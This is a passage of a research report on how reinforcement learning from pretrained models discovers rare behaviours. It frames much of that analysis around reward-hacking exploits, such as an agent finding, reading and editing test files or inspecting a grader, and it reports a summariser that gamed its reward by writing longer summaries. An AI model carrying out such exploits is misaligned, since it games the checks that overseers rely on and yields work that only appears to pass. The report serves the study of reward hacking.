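The k^N term arises because the learner receives no reward until it gets every step right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse *process rewards*, where a checker reports after each token whether the response is correct so far. The learner can then try options at one position until it finds the right one and move on to the next. The worst case falls from k^N to about N × k, again divided by γ². For 20 joystick choices among 18 actions, N × k is 360. In the experiment, process rewards did raise the probability of the correct response in the four hopeless clusters.

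Easier practice problems can have a similar effect. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE on a simple task of intercepting a target. A curriculum that begins with easier versions of the task can be necessary for any learning when reward is sparse, but it helps only slightly when reward is dense.

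Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove a stronger result for computations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input. Their algorithm splits a long problem into short blocks, learns to solve the blocks and joins the solutions. The base model needs reasonable coverage of only the short blocks. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 10 steps without error in 35% of attempts, but 100 steps in only 0.003%. The method requires a checker that can grade both the short blocks and the full problem.

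The Montezuma's Revenge agent that learned from a single demonstration had the same advantage, since it always practised short problems with a high α. With most graders for language models, there are no such short problems leading up to an exploit. But a training set may include some by accident, if a model can learn part of an elaborate exploit from a crude loophole in other tasks.

### A lower bound for any method that has to sample

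Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, find that an added exploration mechanism cannot fully get around a small α. They define a *coverage coefficient* as the largest ratio, across responses, of the best policy's probability of giving a response to the base model's probability of giving it, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. When the best policy concentrates on a single response, the coefficient is about 1/α.

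Their proof hides one good response to one prompt among a great many others. The algorithm may draw samples from the base model or from any policy in a linear family, but it learns the features of a response only by sampling it. It can search blindly through the possible settings of the weights, which takes a number of attempts exponential in how many weights there are. Or it can keep drawing from the base model until the hidden response comes up. Foster and colleagues prove that unless an algorithm checks at least an eighth of all possible responses, it needs a number of samples on the order of

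min { e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

where C is the coverage coefficient, d is the number of features and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. Rewards here have a maximum size of 1.

So the coverage coefficient is a lower bound on the amount of sampling needed only when the other two terms are larger. At β = 0.1 the middle term is e^5, or about 148, so the theorem guarantees very little. The guarantee is stronger when the penalty is weak and the model has many features. Those conditions are probably closer to current practice, because many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

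A strong penalty is a separate obstacle, because even the best policy under it can't make any response more than e^(1/β) times as probable as the base model does. At β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. A behaviour that starts with probability 10^−5 can become common, but one that starts at 10^−25 stays negligible even if training works perfectly.

Foster and colleagues distinguish how much an algorithm must sample from how many rewards it needs, and the number of rewards can be small even without good coverage. An algorithm with an exploration bonus can choose informative responses and learn from few rewards, whereas ordinary sampling may need a reward for each of roughly 1/α responses. This difference matters a great deal when a person has to rate each response. When a program does the grading, rewards are easy to obtain, and the main burden is generating the responses, which the bonus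 can't remove.

There is an exception if the algorithm can return to a partial response and try different continuations. Under an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, the work required depends on how well the base model covers each next token, which is a much milder requirement than covering the whole sequence. *Go-Explore* gained a similar advantage by restoring saved positions in the game. Restoring a position is easy for text, because the position is just the words so far, but standard language model training samples each response from the beginning.

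### Where a base model's coverage comes from

Pretraining never rewards a model for solving problems or for cheating, so it isn't obvious why it should leave α at a useful size. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Coverage Principle* that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage as a side effect. They define a *coverage profile* as the share of responses, drawn from the training text's distribution, that the model makes at least N times less probable than that distribution does. A smaller share means better coverage.

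The usual measure of pretraining, average prediction error, adds up over a response, so longer responses look steadily worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile can improve without this dependence on length. They also prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. The link is weaker for training methods such as GRPO, where they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

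More pretraining doesn't always help reinforcement learning. As models trained on a task of finding routes through graphs, their prediction error kept falling, but their coverage sometimes got worse. A model that predicts text better can therefore be a worse starting point.

The argument holds only if the training text contains high-reward responses at a reasonable rate. As a rough guide, a base model should cover familiar exploits such as the lookup table, but an exploit of a flaw specific to one company's private grader won't be in the text. The model would have to assemble that exploit from familiar parts, and its α could be almost anything.

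### Why "out of reach" depends on the sampling budget

A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the common claim that reinforcement learning can't produce behaviour outside the base model's distribution rules out almost nothing if read strictly. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore propose the term *accessible support* for the behaviours that a model can produce with limited sampling, search and training. They distinguish *tail* behaviours, which are rare but appear with enough sampling, from behaviours behind a *barrier*, which require a series of improbable intermediate steps.

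Whether a behaviour is out of reach then depends on how many rollouts the developer can afford. For a few values of α, the numbers are:

| Probability per rollout | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Expected successes in a million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 15% | 10,000 |
| 10^−4 | 0.16% | 100 |
| 1.4 × 10^−5 (the 50-token exploit) | 0.02% | 14 |
| 10^−8 | 0.00002% | 0.01 |
| 10^−25 (the joystick sequence) | about 10^−22 % | 10^−19 |

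The middle column comes from 1 − (1 − α)^16. At α = 10^−4, about one group in 625 contains a success. If the behaviour earns reward on only one prompt, and the run visits that prompt ten times with 16 samples each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1.6%. A developer with a hundred times the sampling budget would probably see it.

Sampling settings can rule out a rare behaviour entirely. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 500 mathematics problems, letting it choose only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Under this rule, an exploit that needs the 51st most probable token has exactly zero probability. They drew 64 responses per problem and found some problems that neither the base model nor its further-trained version ever solved. They take this as a sign of the barrier. But 64 samples are too few to distinguish a probability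 of one in a thousand from one in a trillion, and those probabilities would have very different effects in training.

A rare rewarded behaviour can also become less likely before training first samples it. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a group of rollouts produces an update but contains no example of such a behaviour. Suppose a model solves a task honestly half the time and uses an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts. With groups of 16, 99.8% of groups produce an update but don't contain the exploit. Nearly every update therefore reinforces the honest solutions and not the exploit.

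Plyusov and colleagues show that such updates can reduce the total probability of the rewarded responses that the group missed, even as the overall probability of success rises. In a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, training with medium-sized groups concentrated the policy on a small part of the correct set. This happened less with very small groups, because they often produced no update, and with very large ones, because they missed little. The group sizes that cause this depend on the starting distribution, so the simulation doesn't give a safe group size for language models.

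A rare exploit is most likely to be learned on tasks that the model can't otherwise do. If half of a group of 16 rollouts succeed, one that uses the exploit gets an advantage of 1, the same as any honest success. If every other rollout fails, its advantage is about 3.9. The exploit also has to compete with honest solutions for probability on easy tasks, but not on impossible ones.

### When partial steps raise the chance of success

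α describes the starting policy, but the probability of a complete behaviour can grow before training ever samples it, if its parts earn reward separately. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this for a model that chooses one of several fixed operations at each step and hears only whether the final answer is right. For each operation they take the chance of success when the model chooses it and divide by the chance when it doesn't. If the ratio is above 1, training makes the operation more frequent, and if it is below 1, less frequent.

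If every correct step raises the chance of success by a fixed proportion, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. If partial correctness gives no benefit, the number of updates can grow exponentially. An example of the second case is a parity problem, in which the model must work out which bits of a string to multiply together. Getting all but one of the choices right is no better than guessing. Half of all rollouts earn a reward in that problem, so frequent reward doesn't help unless it favours the right steps.

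The favourable result from Barzilai and colleagues counts updates but leaves out the sampling needed to find a successful rollout. They train only on successes and resample until they get one. With a very small α, that sampling would take up most of the computation.

Still, the ratio suggests how an initially rare exploit might become much more likely. Suppose cheating takes three steps: finding the test file, reading it and editing it. Reading the tests also helps a model write a correct program, so training may make the first two steps common. Only the edit would then remain rare, and the exploit's probability could rise a thousandfold before any rollout has cheated. Training doesn't make an exploit more likely in this way if its early steps are useless or harmful to honest work. That case looks more like Pitfall, where agents learned to stand still because of the penalties along the way.

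### Exploits that work on every prompt

An exploit that works on every prompt has many more chances to earn reward than the solution to one hard problem. But those extra chances help only if a success on one prompt also makes the exploit more probable on the others.

Suppose a training set has 100,000 prompts with 16 samples each, and the exploit has a probability of 10^−5 on every prompt. One pass produces about 16 hits, nearly all on different prompts. If the policy stored a separate probability for each prompt, a hit would raise the probability only on the prompt where it occurred, and the first hit on any given prompt would take more than 6,000 passes on average. If learning transfers completely between prompts and each hit raises the probability by 20%, 16 hits multiply it by about 18. The next pass would contain about 300 hits, and the exploit would soon be common on all prompts.

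Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that transfer can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If the correct response has a probability of at least 1/C on each prompt, the learner needs about C samples to see it once. A simple method draws that many for every training prompt, while the paper's method does so only for a limited selection, chosen by checking which prompts the current models get wrong. C then determines only how many rollouts are needed to get started. With C at 10,000 and a target error of 1%, the simple method needs roughly a hundred times as many rollouts. The result assumes that one model in the family under study solves every prompt, which is plausible for an exploit that works the same way each time.

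Other results show that transfer can fail. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiment, the model used a single set of weights for all 32 clusters, but success on the easier ones didn't lead to success on the four that started below 10^−12. However, the clusters had little in common, and much of what the model had to learn was specific to each.

Barzilai and colleagues give an example in which training favours a behaviour that works half the time over one that always works. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The grader accepts "1, 1" after either prompt but "2, 2" only after a 1. If the model starts out writing 1 with a probability below one third, training drives it towards "2, 2" and it ends with half the possible reward. This happens even with unlimited samples per update, when the better response is always among the samples.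 In the same way, training could favour a behaviour the model already produces more often over an exploit that works on every prompt.

A general method of honest work, such as testing a program on small inputs, can be reinforced by successes on many prompts, just as an exploit can. The specific answer to one problem can't benefit directly from successes on other problems, although the skills behind it can. Transfer therefore favours general behaviours over specific ones, and it favours exploits only because many of them are general.

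The claim that exploits gain in this way from hits on other prompts is an inference from the arithmetic and these simplified models, and it needs a direct test. One could train two copies of a base model with the same number of rollouts, placing a loophole in every task for one copy and in a single task for the other. If the inference is right, the first copy should become more likely to use the exploit even on prompts where none of its rollouts have yet used it.

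## Experiments that compare pretrained and untrained starting points

If the starting policy matters as much as the theory implies, changing it while keeping the same learning algorithm should change what the agent finds during training. Several groups have run versions of this test on language models, in Minecraft and in toy worlds.

### Raising and suppressing one behaviour

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how often a model wrote out a particular 14-word film quotation, and then ran reinforcement learning. The reward was sparse. A response received between 0.5 and 1 if it contained the quotation, with less for extra text around it, and 0 otherwise.

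The experiment started from four open-weight models, and two altered copies were made of each. The "raised" copy was trained to imitate film quotations, with the target quotation making up 20% of the examples. For the "suppressed" copy, the training objective was reversed to make the target quotation less likely. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the target quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

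| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that started above 3% ended above 90%, and every model that started at zero stayed there. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case, because the same network learned the quotation perfectly from one starting point and not at all from the other two. The unmodified Qwen3-8B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B because it never happened to produce the quotation.

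The results in between are harder to interpret. Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its success rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.48% to about 10%. At the starting rate, roughly one rollout in 200 contains the quotation, so the model had some successes to learn from. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, spent about 40 training steps on a plateau before it improved. If the length of the plateau grows as 1/α, where α is the starting probability, a model that starts at 0.48% would need nearly 300 steps to begin improving. Qwen3-1.7B might therefore have risen above 10% with more training.

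The zeros don't rule out learning with much more sampling, because a behaviour with a true probability of 0.03% would fail to appear in 10,000 samples about one time in twenty.

### A hand-built dense reward

Clay and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with a dense one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target, so that a response with half the quotation correct earned some reward. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, up from 10%. Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero.

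They also tried a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so there is one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. Both include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

For the dense reward, a second language model read each response and checked it for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the double-counted pair. The milestones were worth between 0.05 and 0.25 each and 0.6 together. The near miss of 118 also earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. There were penalties for going round in circles and for leaving out the final answer box. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave these shares of correct answers, out of 128 samples:

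| Training | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The model went from 10.2% to 92.2%, combining pieces of reasoning it already produced separately into complete solutions. Some of these solutions differed from the derivation used to train the raised copy.

Under the dense reward, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. A response without the right answer can earn at most 0.6, so the model had apparently learned nearly everything except the last step. Partial credit can bring a policy close to a rare behaviour, but the policy still has to sample the final step before training can reinforce it.

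In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the dense reward worked well from starting points of 0.48% and 3.9%, but every copy that started at zero on the quotation or the AIME problem ended at zero. They conclude that a dense enough reward can teach behaviours with vanishing probability under the base model. Their data support a narrower claim, because 0.48% and 3.9% are small but far from vanishing.

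The starting probability also does not fully explain the sparse-reward results. Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the AIME problem. At 3.9%, a model succeeds about once in 26 attempts, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. One possible reason for the difference is that the quotation is a fixed string, whereas a correct solution can take many forms, and reinforcing one makes the others only somewhat more likely.

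Both targets are toy examples, and the designers had to know the answer beforehand to create either dense reward. Nobody can design such a reward for an exploit they haven't thought of, although a grader that gives credit for passing some of the tests may accidentally reward part of an exploit.

### What random rewards do

A behaviour can also become more common in training without earning more reward than the alternatives. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from the Qwen family improve at mathematics even when the reward is random or wrong. To test how much this depends on the training prompts, Clay and colleagues gave each response a random reward between 0 and 1 and trained on either a narrow or a broad set of prompts.

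Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts from chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

OLMo 3, a model from another family, got worse in both cases. When it was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its performance in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed after about 400 steps. When it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, it got worse mostly in mathematics. Its score on school-level problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%.

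Clay and colleagues explain the narrow case by saying that common responses collect more of the random rewards, so training makes the model's usual answers even more likely. This helps if those answers are right and hurts otherwise. The explanation seems incomplete, because once the algorithm subtracts the average reward, common responses also receive more of the random penalties. Something else must determine which way training shifts the model, either chance drift or another feature of the algorithm, such as the limit on how far a token's probability can rise.

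If a base model already cheats on some attempts, an increase in cheating during training doesn't by itself prove that the reward caused the increase. A control run with random reward on the same prompts would help to show whether it did.

### Minecraft with and without pretraining

Clay and colleagues changed the probability of one narrow behaviour. The closest experiment to a hard Atari game with a pretrained player is an older one in Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so a second network, trained on about 2,000 hours of labelled play, inferred the key presses and mouse movements.

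The agent saw the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, acting 20 times a second. Its goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which more often than not takes a skilled person over 20 minutes. It earned reward for each item along the way, starting with a wooden log. Even getting the log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacks half the time would have about a 10^−18 chance of doing that.

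Baker and colleagues ran the same policy-gradient method for about 1.3 million episodes from several starting points. The agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably. The agent that started from the pretrained network learned every step up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, then got stuck on smelting the iron.

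The pretraining videos included people smelting, but Baker and colleagues think the network was still too unlikely to try it, even when it had a furnace and ore. After pretraining, exploration was still a problem, but only much later in the game.

They then trained the pretrained network further on a subset of the same videos, those about the first minutes of a new game, and ran reinforcement learning from there. This agent got past smelting. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For people with the same goal, the rates were 57%, 15% and 12%.

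However, better early performance didn't guarantee a better result. Another version, trained on recordings of people building houses, made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original pretrained network, while the version trained on early-game videos made 2.5 times as many. Yet in preliminary tests, the house-building version did worse after reinforcement learning. The result presumably depends on how likely the starting policy is to attempt the later steps, and skill at the first steps is a poor measure of that.

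The run also needed a penalty for drifting from the pretrained network. Without it, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, having got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues believe that while the agent was learning to chop wood, it forgot skills it hadn't yet had a chance to use. The penalty can keep a policy away from rare behaviour, as the theory predicts, but here it preserved rare skills until they became useful, so removing it could either help or hurt.

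### Two smaller comparisons

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, used a small simulated world to separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of "thinking". An agent could move around a 5 by 5 grid and could also output the letters A, B or C, which changed nothing in the grid. In pretraining, it imitated a player who output A before heading to the lower right corner and B before heading to the upper left. The new task was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence.

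Two of the four agents started from pretrained weights and two from random weights, and in each pair only one could output letters. Both agents that started from random weights failed, so being able to output letters did not help without pretraining. Of the two pretrained agents, the one that could output letters learned much faster. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second.

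The pretrained agent without letters also made some progress, which surprised Hanna and Corrado. Moving down two or three times in a row had the same effect as the letter A, because in pretraining such runs had usually continued to the corner. An accidental run could therefore start a learned routine, although the agent found these runs less easily than a single letter.

In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) report a less clean experiment with real language. They trained a small model to summarise a passage for a second model, which then answered a question about the passage. The reward depended on how well the answer matched the correct one. In four runs with a model trained from scratch, the reward never rose and the output turned into nonsense. With a published pretrained version of the same network, T5, the reward rose.

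Stöpler and colleagues first trained the "from scratch" model to predict the next word on 70 million tokens of text, then alternated between that and the summarising game, so the model did not learn from reward alone. They also chose the training settings by testing them on the pretrained model. The experiment therefore compares a little pretraining with a lot, using settings that favour the model with more, and it suggests that having learned *some* language isn't enough.

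With no penalty for length, the successful runs drifted towards a shortcut, earning reward by writing longer summaries. The summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%, and in a preliminary run one model simply copied the passage. The model trained from scratch never learned this shortcut. Here, starting from a pretrained model made it possible to learn both the intended skill and the shortcut.

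### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Human players also bring prior knowledge to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. They gave players no instructions and redrew the graphics to hide one kind of familiar cue at a time, without changing the underlying game. Each version had 120 players.

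| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original graphics | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform tile coloured, so objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. With all the cues hidden, players died about 40 times instead of three and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep people playing.

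"Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" tested a curiosity-driven agent on a simplified version of its game, because the full version was too hard for the agent. Hiding most kinds of visual cue made no difference to the agent, which had no prior expectations about what they meant. With the original graphics, people finished the simplified game in about 3,000 actions, while the agent took about 4 million.

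Much of the human advantage in games like the hard Atari ones comes from knowing what is worth trying, and the agents trained on those Atari games lacked this knowledge. A language model is pretrained on text about keys, doors and ladders, and also about graders and test files.

The same knowledge can also keep players from finding reward. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a robot, a princess and several rewards at invisible locations. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. This is the strongest argument that the Atari evidence applies to exploits, because a model that understands a task well may do it as intended and never try anything else.

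### How early tokens choose a strategy

A language model can commit to a plan by writing a few words. If z stands for the plan at the start of a response and y for the high-reward behaviour, the probability of the behaviour is a sum over plans:

P(y) = Σ P(z) × P(y | z)

Suppose a model opens 3% of its responses by deciding to look at how the grader works, and one in ten of those responses ends in an exploit. At least 0.3% of all responses then end in an exploit, even if it takes hundreds of tokens to carry out. The exploit is rare mostly because the model rarely opens this way. Training on a successful response reinforces its opening words, so later responses will begin that way more often.

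A random policy in Minecraft has no such shortcut. To keep hitting the tree, it has to pick the same action 60 times in a row, and it could pick a different one at any step.

Hanna and Corrado give a condition under which thinking before acting makes success easier to find. Let p₀ be the chance of reaching the goal by acting directly, p_c the chance of having a particular thought, and p₁ the chance of reaching the goal after that thought. Thinking helps if p_c × p₁ is greater than p₀. The starting policy determines all three probabilities.

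Hanna and Corrado also measured how much a good thought can help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct added five four-digit numbers correctly 5% of the time, and 96% of the time when they wrote the correct running totals into the prompt. Because they supplied the totals, the test doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce them itself.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short strategy before acting on it, so that training explores different strategies instead of different clicks or keystrokes. The paper reports that this method outperformed other exploration methods in coding, tool use, computer interfaces and simulated physical environments, and solved tasks that were too hard for the base model.

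### Changing the prompt of a robot

The clearest evidence that changing strategy can find reward where noise fails comes from robotics. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) used pretrained robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One policy, told to close a microwave, never succeeded in the initial tests. It picked up a nearby mug instead, probably because its training included a similar scene where the task was to put the mug in the microwave.

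A second model then processed videos of the failures and generated other instructions. The policy succeeded when given "Push on the microwave door until it shuts", with no change to its weights. Reinforcement learning could start from those first successes, and training gradually returned to the original instruction so that the policy would learn to follow it too.

The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks at the start of training and after 120 steps.

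| Exploration method | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on actions | 0% → 93.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Noise on the network's weights | 0% → 0% | 33.3% → 0% | 47.1% → 0% |
| Novelty bonus (RND) | 0% → 6.2% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Dense reward for progress | 0% → 97.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| New instructions | 24.4% → 100% | 4.3% → 77.7% | 0% → 81.8% |

With ordinary action noise, the success rate on task A rose from an observed zero to 93.5%, so a policy that shows no successes at the start may still have a small but useful probability of success. Tasks B and C look more like Pitfall, since the success rate stayed at zero with action noise, the novelty bonus and even a dense reward.

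Adding noise to the weights, by contrast, produced successes in a third to a half of the early attempts on tasks B and C, but the success rate fell to zero as training went on. Finding reward did not guarantee learning from it, as was also true of the early agents that sometimes reached the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

Task C comes closest to learning from nothing. The policy still had no observed success after 30 steps, but it later reached 81.8%. It was training on several tasks at once, so it may have transferred a skill from another task. It may also have found a success by chance later in training. Jiang and colleagues say their result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the skill did transfer, then training on another task made the behaviour reachable.

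Random rewordings of the instruction did no better than action noise. The gain came from using a model to examine what had gone wrong and propose a fix. Jiang and colleagues note that new instructions can only produce movements the policy has already learned.

The method helped much less with language models. On programming problems, it sped up early learning, but ordinary training had better results by the end. On AIME problems, the final results were equal. One possible reason is that a language model already varies its plan from one response to the next, so a new prompt adds less.

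### A novelty bonus built from the model's own knowledge

Atari researchers had to invent measures of novelty, such as pseudo-counts, for networks that knew nothing. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used what the pretrained model already represents. They averaged the model's internal activations over a response to get a list of numbers, h, that roughly captures its content. The bonus for a response is

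hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group of responses

The constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large when a response differs from the rest of its group in a direction few others share, so a proof that uses a different method should earn a larger bonus than one that rewords another proof in the group. During training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

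On 2024 AIME problems, a model trained this way solved as many with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained with plain GRPO did with 256. Its answers were also less probable under the base model. GRPO's answers were more probable under the base model than the base model's own answers, as expected from sharpening, where training mostly makes already common behaviour more common. An improbable answer doesn't necessarily show a new ability, but plain GRPO was clearly exploring less than it could.

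How much the bonus helps depends on the quality of the starting model. Tuyls and colleagues tested this without any training, using the same measure to choose varied answers from a large pool. The strongest models almost always benefited, while the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed when they made sampling so random that answers became incoherent, because nonsense can look novel, much like the noisy-TV problem in Atari.

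GRPO normally learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. With a bonus like this, the rewards in such a group differ, so the update favours the more unusual failures. Unlike *Go-Explore*, the method has no memory, because it calculates the bonus afresh for each batch.

### Language models in games they have to figure out

So far in this report, exploration has meant trying different things *across training*, over many rollouts, with the weights changing in response. An agent can also explore *within one episode* by testing an action, observing the result and changing its plan while its weights stay fixed. The old Atari agents could do very little of this. A language model with its history in its context can do it in principle, and games are a convenient way to test how well it does.

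Early results were poor. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 23 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, into written descriptions of the screen and had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters play them without further training. The models scored below 10% of the human level in over 90% of the conditions. Asking them to reason step by step helped in some games but not in others. Giving them a summary of the game's manual or a sample of expert play helped most, more than doubling their scores on average.

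*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that several small models, including GPT-5 Mini, did no better than a random walk in mazes of 5 by 4 cells or larger. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that current models explore badly by default in simulated households and crafting tasks, but perform better when trained specifically to explore.

The best models' results have changed within a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, which makes it the nearest current equivalent of a hard-exploration game. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring heavily penalizes trial and error. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a good human player gets 1% for that level, although thinking between actions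 does not lower the score.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, up from the previous record of 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special test setup, in results published in December. These scores mean it is no longer plausible that pretrained models can't explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently.

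Much of the progress came from the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning as it played and compress its history when the history got too long. With both settings on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They scored 99% on the public games without changing any weights, using Claude Opus 4.8 and a second model for the games where Opus did badly. Each action tests a hypothesis about the rules, so a few dozen actions can replace millions of random joystick moves.

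It is less certain how far the skill generalises. ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic finished Opus 5, and The Decoder reports that the model improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games. When a game in that set combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. It may have learned some of its exploration through reinforcement learning on similar games.

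Knowledge can also mislead a model, as it misled the people who ran straight to the princess. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Later models evidently do this less, at least in these games.

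### From one episode to a whole training run

Exploring well within an episode raises the chance that a single rollout contains a rare success. For example, if an exploit requires editing a particular test file, a model that answers in one go has to guess the file's name and contents. An agent that can list files, read them and run commands only has to decide to look and then decide to use what it finds. Its probability of carrying out the exploit is the product of the probabilities of those two decisions, which may be thousands of times larger than the probability of a correct guess.

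Either decision may be uncommon. In ARC-AGI-3 the model isn't told the goal, so it has to search for it. In most training tasks the instructions state the goal, and a model that takes them at face value has no reason to inspect the grader. That model is like the players with the princess, at least until an honest approach fails and it starts to investigate why.

Lessons from one episode also don't automatically help an agent in the next. Epoch AI had leading models play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model doesn't even have notes from its other rollouts, so an exploit it discovers in one can help in the others only through the weight update that follows.

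## Measurements of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

A model that answers more questions correctly after training may have learned something new, or it may more often produce correct answers that the base model produced occasionally. Since 2025, several groups have tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves a problem, training didn't have to discover the solution.

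### How pass@k works

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the shape of pass@k curves by averaging this probability over a benchmark's problems.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore usually make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one of them:

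pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 128 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is about 75%.

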